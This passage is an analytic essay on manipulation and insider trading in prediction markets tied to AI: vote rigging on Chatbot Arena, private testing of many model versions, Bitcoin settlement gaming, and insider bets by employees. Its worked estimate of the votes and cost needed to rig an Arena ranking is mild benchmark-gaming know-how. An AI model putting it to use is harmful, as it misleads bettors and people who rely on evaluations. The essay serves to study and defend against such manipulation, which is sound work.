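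A market on an AI laboratory's release date creates the same incentive. An engineer who has bet that a model won't be out by June could be slow to fix the last bug. If each share pays $1, the engineer's expected gain is the number of shares multiplied by the change in probability. With 10,000 NO shares, raising the chance of a delay from 60% to 70% is worth $1,000.

In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das model markets in which some of the people who decide the outcome don't bet. Betting on Chatbot Arena is an example, because most of its voters presumably have no money on the result. Their votes limit how much a bettor can sway the result, even though they aren't trying to stop him.

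### Evidence from five-minute Bitcoin bets

Strong field evidence of outcome manipulation comes from a Polymarket contract unrelated to AI. Launched in February 2026, it let people bet on whether Bitcoin's price would be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Dai and colleagues studied trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, and found that after the launch, net order flow (the imbalance between buying and selling) jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. Part of the price movement then reversed within another ten seconds. This suggests manipulation, because prices don't usually reverse like that after real news but do when someone pushes them and then stops.

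The researchers classified the 10% of windows with the most unusual last-second trading as manipulated. In normal windows, a side that traders had given at least a 90% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time. In the manipulated windows, such a side lost 34% of the time when the last-second trading went against it. This comparison exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because any burst of trading, whatever the motive, makes an upset more likely.

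A change in the rules provides better evidence. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on Bitcoin's average price over a period, which it soon set to the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the final ten seconds could then move the result only a sixth as much, and the unusual trading largely disappeared. Dai and colleagues had used accounts' profits to identify 921 likely manipulators. These accounts made $7.4 million in manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, since the researchers had picked them for doing well, but a 99.9% fall is hard to explain that way.

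Contracts on the "top AI model" also settle on a score that some traders can influence, at a time known in advance. Settling on the average score over the last month would help less here, because the Arena calculates its scores from accumulated votes. A dishonest vote cast in November still counts on 31 December unless the operators remove it, so a manipulator would only have to start earlier.

### How few votes can change a ranking

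The Arena calculates its scores with Bradley–Terry, a statistical method that estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a model with a 2-point lead wins about 50.3% of direct comparisons with the runner-up, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. A few votes can therefore reverse a 2-point lead.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing just two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to put a different model first. Both the old and new leaders were versions of GPT-4. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. In a separate set of 3,355 comparisons, changing the leader required removing 92, or 2.7% of the total.

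The researchers were testing how fragile rankings are by looking for the votes whose removal would do the most damage. Visitors to the site can't delete other people's votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) comes closer to what a manipulator could do, because it simulates adding votes. In the simulations, which were based on about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's rank. The researchers also tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. They worked offline to avoid contaminating the real leaderboard, so their results don't show how many such votes the operators would catch.

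Suppose a trader has bought 10,000 YES shares at 40 cents each on a model slightly behind the leader. If 500 votes would raise the model's chance of finishing first from 40% to 70%, they would add $3,000 to the expected value of his shares. Casting them at one a minute would take a little over eight hours and cost about $170 at $20 an hour. Even with a 20% chance that the operators discover and remove all the votes, he can expect to gain about $2,200. He also risks losing his account and possibly facing prosecution, and those risks may be the main deterrent.

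To make much money by manipulating an outcome, a trader needs a market where he can buy many shares. In a market under Hanson's rule with b = 100, nobody who starts buying at 40% can make more than about $92. Thin trading therefore makes outcome manipulation less profitable, although it makes price manipulation cheaper. Popular leaderboard contracts are the most at risk of outcome manipulation, but they are also the hardest to misprice for long.

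Both studies of the Arena reanalysed old votes. They are evidence that rigging is feasible, but not proof that anyone has rigged the Arena to win a bet.

### Private tests and published winners

AI companies have a far larger stake in the Arena than most bettors, because first place is valuable publicity. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies can improve their position without false votes. Using data on about 2 million comparisons between January 2024 and April 2025, the researchers found that some companies had tested several versions of a model privately and could publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google.

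The best score is partly luck, as in a contest with many entries. If a company tests 20 identical copies, and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest score will be about 19 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models, without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

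The paper also reports a simulation of companies that test many versions. Its summary of the findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. These figures can't both be right for the same spread of scores, since testing more versions should increase the gain.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected the 100-point figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation, and that this spread determines the gain. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said that the two identical copies had scored within each other's margins of error, that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit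 as many versions as the site had room for.

LMArena is right that new votes dilute the luck in a score. If a score is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 unbiased votes reduce the error to about 10 points, and 18,000 reduce it to about 2. But a contract may settle a few days after a release, before many new votes have come in, and even an 11-point error would be decisive if the top two models were closer than that. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but the label doesn't affect a contract that pays on the displayed score.

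The two sides also disagree about whether picking the best-scoring version is cheating. LMArena sees it as a service that helps companies find their best model. That view is fair when the versions really differ, because the company then releases a model that voters prefer. But Arena voters' preferences are a narrower measure than general ability. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefits elsewhere. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to the real leaderboard.

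Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena also has an interest in defending its product. I think the evidence that companies could test privately and choose what to publish is fairly strong, but the evidence on how many points they gained is much weaker.

For a trader, the timing of a gain may matter more than its size. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it the next day. Singh and colleagues interpret Google's quick return as a sign that companies were testing several versions at once. A contract settling on the 20th would have paid on OpenAI and one settling on the 21st on Google, though what either company could build had barely changed. The people who ran the private tests may have known roughly where their next model would rank.

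### A bet on Google's own list

In the clearest criminal case, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used confidential business information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*).

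The bets were about people's searches, not the ability of AI models. Reuters' *US charges Google engineer with insider trading on Polymarket* (2026) says they were on which names would appear on Google's most-searched list, including long shots such as the musician D4vd. According to AP's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*, prosecutors say the engineer first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar and switched after internal data showed D4vd ahead. Google published the list on 4 December 2025. Armstrong & Getty's *Google Employee Charged in Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (2026) reports that he entered no plea at his first court appearance, and that Google put him on leave and called using confidential information to bet a severe breach of its policy.

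These are allegations, and they don't include changing the list. The case is still relevant to AI contracts because many of them also settle when a company announces a model release or a score. The company decides when to make the announcement, and some of its employees know the answer weeks earlier.

OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026 over bets on prediction markets. Bets made shortly before it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 had also looked suspicious, but good timing alone is weak evidence of inside information. If 200 people each bet at random on one of ten possible release weeks, about 20 will be right, and those 20 will seem well informed to anyone who looks only at the winners. An account that was repeatedly right about one company but no better than average about others would be stronger evidence.

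Information can leak through a market even when traders can't win cash. In 2023, trading on Manifold revealed that a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI was coming.

### Should insiders trade?

The argument for letting insiders trade is that prediction markets exist to collect information, and insiders have the best information. If people who have seen a model do a task hold only 10% of the money, the price may still be far too low, as in the earlier example, where it was 14.4%. A well-funded employee could move the price close to the correct value, and the public would learn something that the company might have preferred to hide.

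The public gains more when the employee trades early. Suppose a market is open for 90 days at a price of 20%, and an insider raises it to 90% on the last day. If the event happens, the average Brier score over the period improves only from 0.640 to 0.633. An insider usually has reason to buy quietly and keep the price low until she has all the shares she wants, so the public may get most of the information only shortly before the official announcement.

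The profit also comes out of other traders' pockets, and they may leave. Suppose a dealer offers to buy and sell shares in an event with an even chance. A fraction a of his customers know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. A purchase is therefore a sign that the event will happen, and to break even he has to charge

(1 + a)/2

for a YES share and pay (1 − a)/2 for one. With 10% insiders he sells at 55 cents and buys at 45. With 30%, he sells at 65 and buys at 35. Consider a researcher who has tested the previous model and thinks the chance is 60%. She would buy at 55 cents but not at 65, so her knowledge no longer reaches the price. The market then depends on insiders, and has little to offer on questions where there aren't any.

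This effect may be smaller in practice. Dai and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Kalshi by Bartlett and O'Hara, which found that the gap between buying and selling prices was only modestly wider where informed traders were a greater threat. Market makers could afford to keep the gap narrow because they made money from ordinary traders, who bet too heavily on one side. This suggests that people may keep trading despite the threat, though at the expense of ordinary traders.

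Employees who trade on confidential information also break a duty to their employer, whatever the effect on prices. The chance to profit gives them a reason to look at files they don't need, keep a result from colleagues until they have finished buying, or influence a release date. A company that wants its employees' knowledge can ask for it openly through an internal market, which gives it a forecast without strangers losing money. Employees can still influence the projects they bet on, however. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that Hewlett-Packard, Yahoo! and Google had all used internal markets by 2007.

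### Release dates and abilities

Knowing when a model will come out is different from knowing what it can do, though arguments about insiders often treat everything they know as equally useful to the public. The Microsoft executive who said in March 2023 that GPT-4 was imminent moved Manifold's market on the launch but revealed nothing about the model's abilities. The Hypermind participant who stayed out of the question on GPT-4's MMLU score, having already seen the score, did know something about what the model could do.

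Contracts that appear to be about an AI system's ability often reward traders more for knowing its release date than for knowing what it can do. Suppose a contract pays $1 a share if a company's next model publicly passes a test by 30 June. Outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the model can pass and, independently, a 20% chance that it will be released in time, so the price is 10 cents. An employee who learns that the model can pass should value a share at 20 cents, while one who learns only that the release is set for May should value it at 50 cents. If the price jumps from 10 to 50 cents, a reader may think that the model has passed the test in private when a trader has only learned the release date.

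A conditional contract avoids this confusion by returning everyone's stakes if the model isn't out by 30 June. Its price would start at 50%, stay there if traders learned only the release date, and rise close to 100% if they learned that the model can pass. The contract would therefore attract the information that outsiders want most, and would make inside knowledge of a model's ability more profitable.

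The public usually gains little from learning a release date a week early, but knowing that an unreleased model can do something dangerous could matter a great deal. A bet is a poor way to give that warning, even though the case for tolerating insider bets is most appealing here. Nobody can tell from a rising price what an employee saw or how carefully she tested it, and the bet gives her a financial interest in the danger being real. She can convey much more by reporting directly to a regulator or an outside evaluator.

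### Rules in 2026

US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Dai and colleagues note that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator, reaffirmed this standard for event contracts in a 2026 staff advisory. By that standard, a contract on a leaderboard that hundreds of votes might reorder deserves more scrutiny than one on a test with hidden questions and an independent judge. A contract on a release date is harder to classify, because only the company can change the date, but it can do so with one decision.

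Prosecutors also applied existing law to insiders. Besides the Google engineer, they charged a US Army sergeant in 2026 over bets on the capture of Venezuela's leader. Both cases involve information that allegedly belonged to an employer. An outsider who tests a public model fifty times and bets on the results also knows more than other traders, but she learned it through her own research, which prediction markets are meant to reward.

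Polymarket's new settlement rule for its Bitcoin contracts made manipulation unprofitable, so no one had to identify the manipulators. Polymarket announced the rule a month after Dai and colleagues first published their findings on 30 June. Some AI contracts could use the same idea. A contract might require a model to lead the Arena by more than the margin of error, or count only votes cast after the model's release, which would remove the luck in privately tested scores. Neither rule would stop an employee who knows the result from betting on it, so companies would still need to forbid such bets and enforce the ban.

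Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so anyone can trace an account's bets, though the accounts don't carry their owners' names. Investigators can spot a suspicious pattern fairly easily, but they need other evidence to connect it to a person. The record is little help against price manipulation, because a trade meant to mislead looks the same there as an honest mistake.
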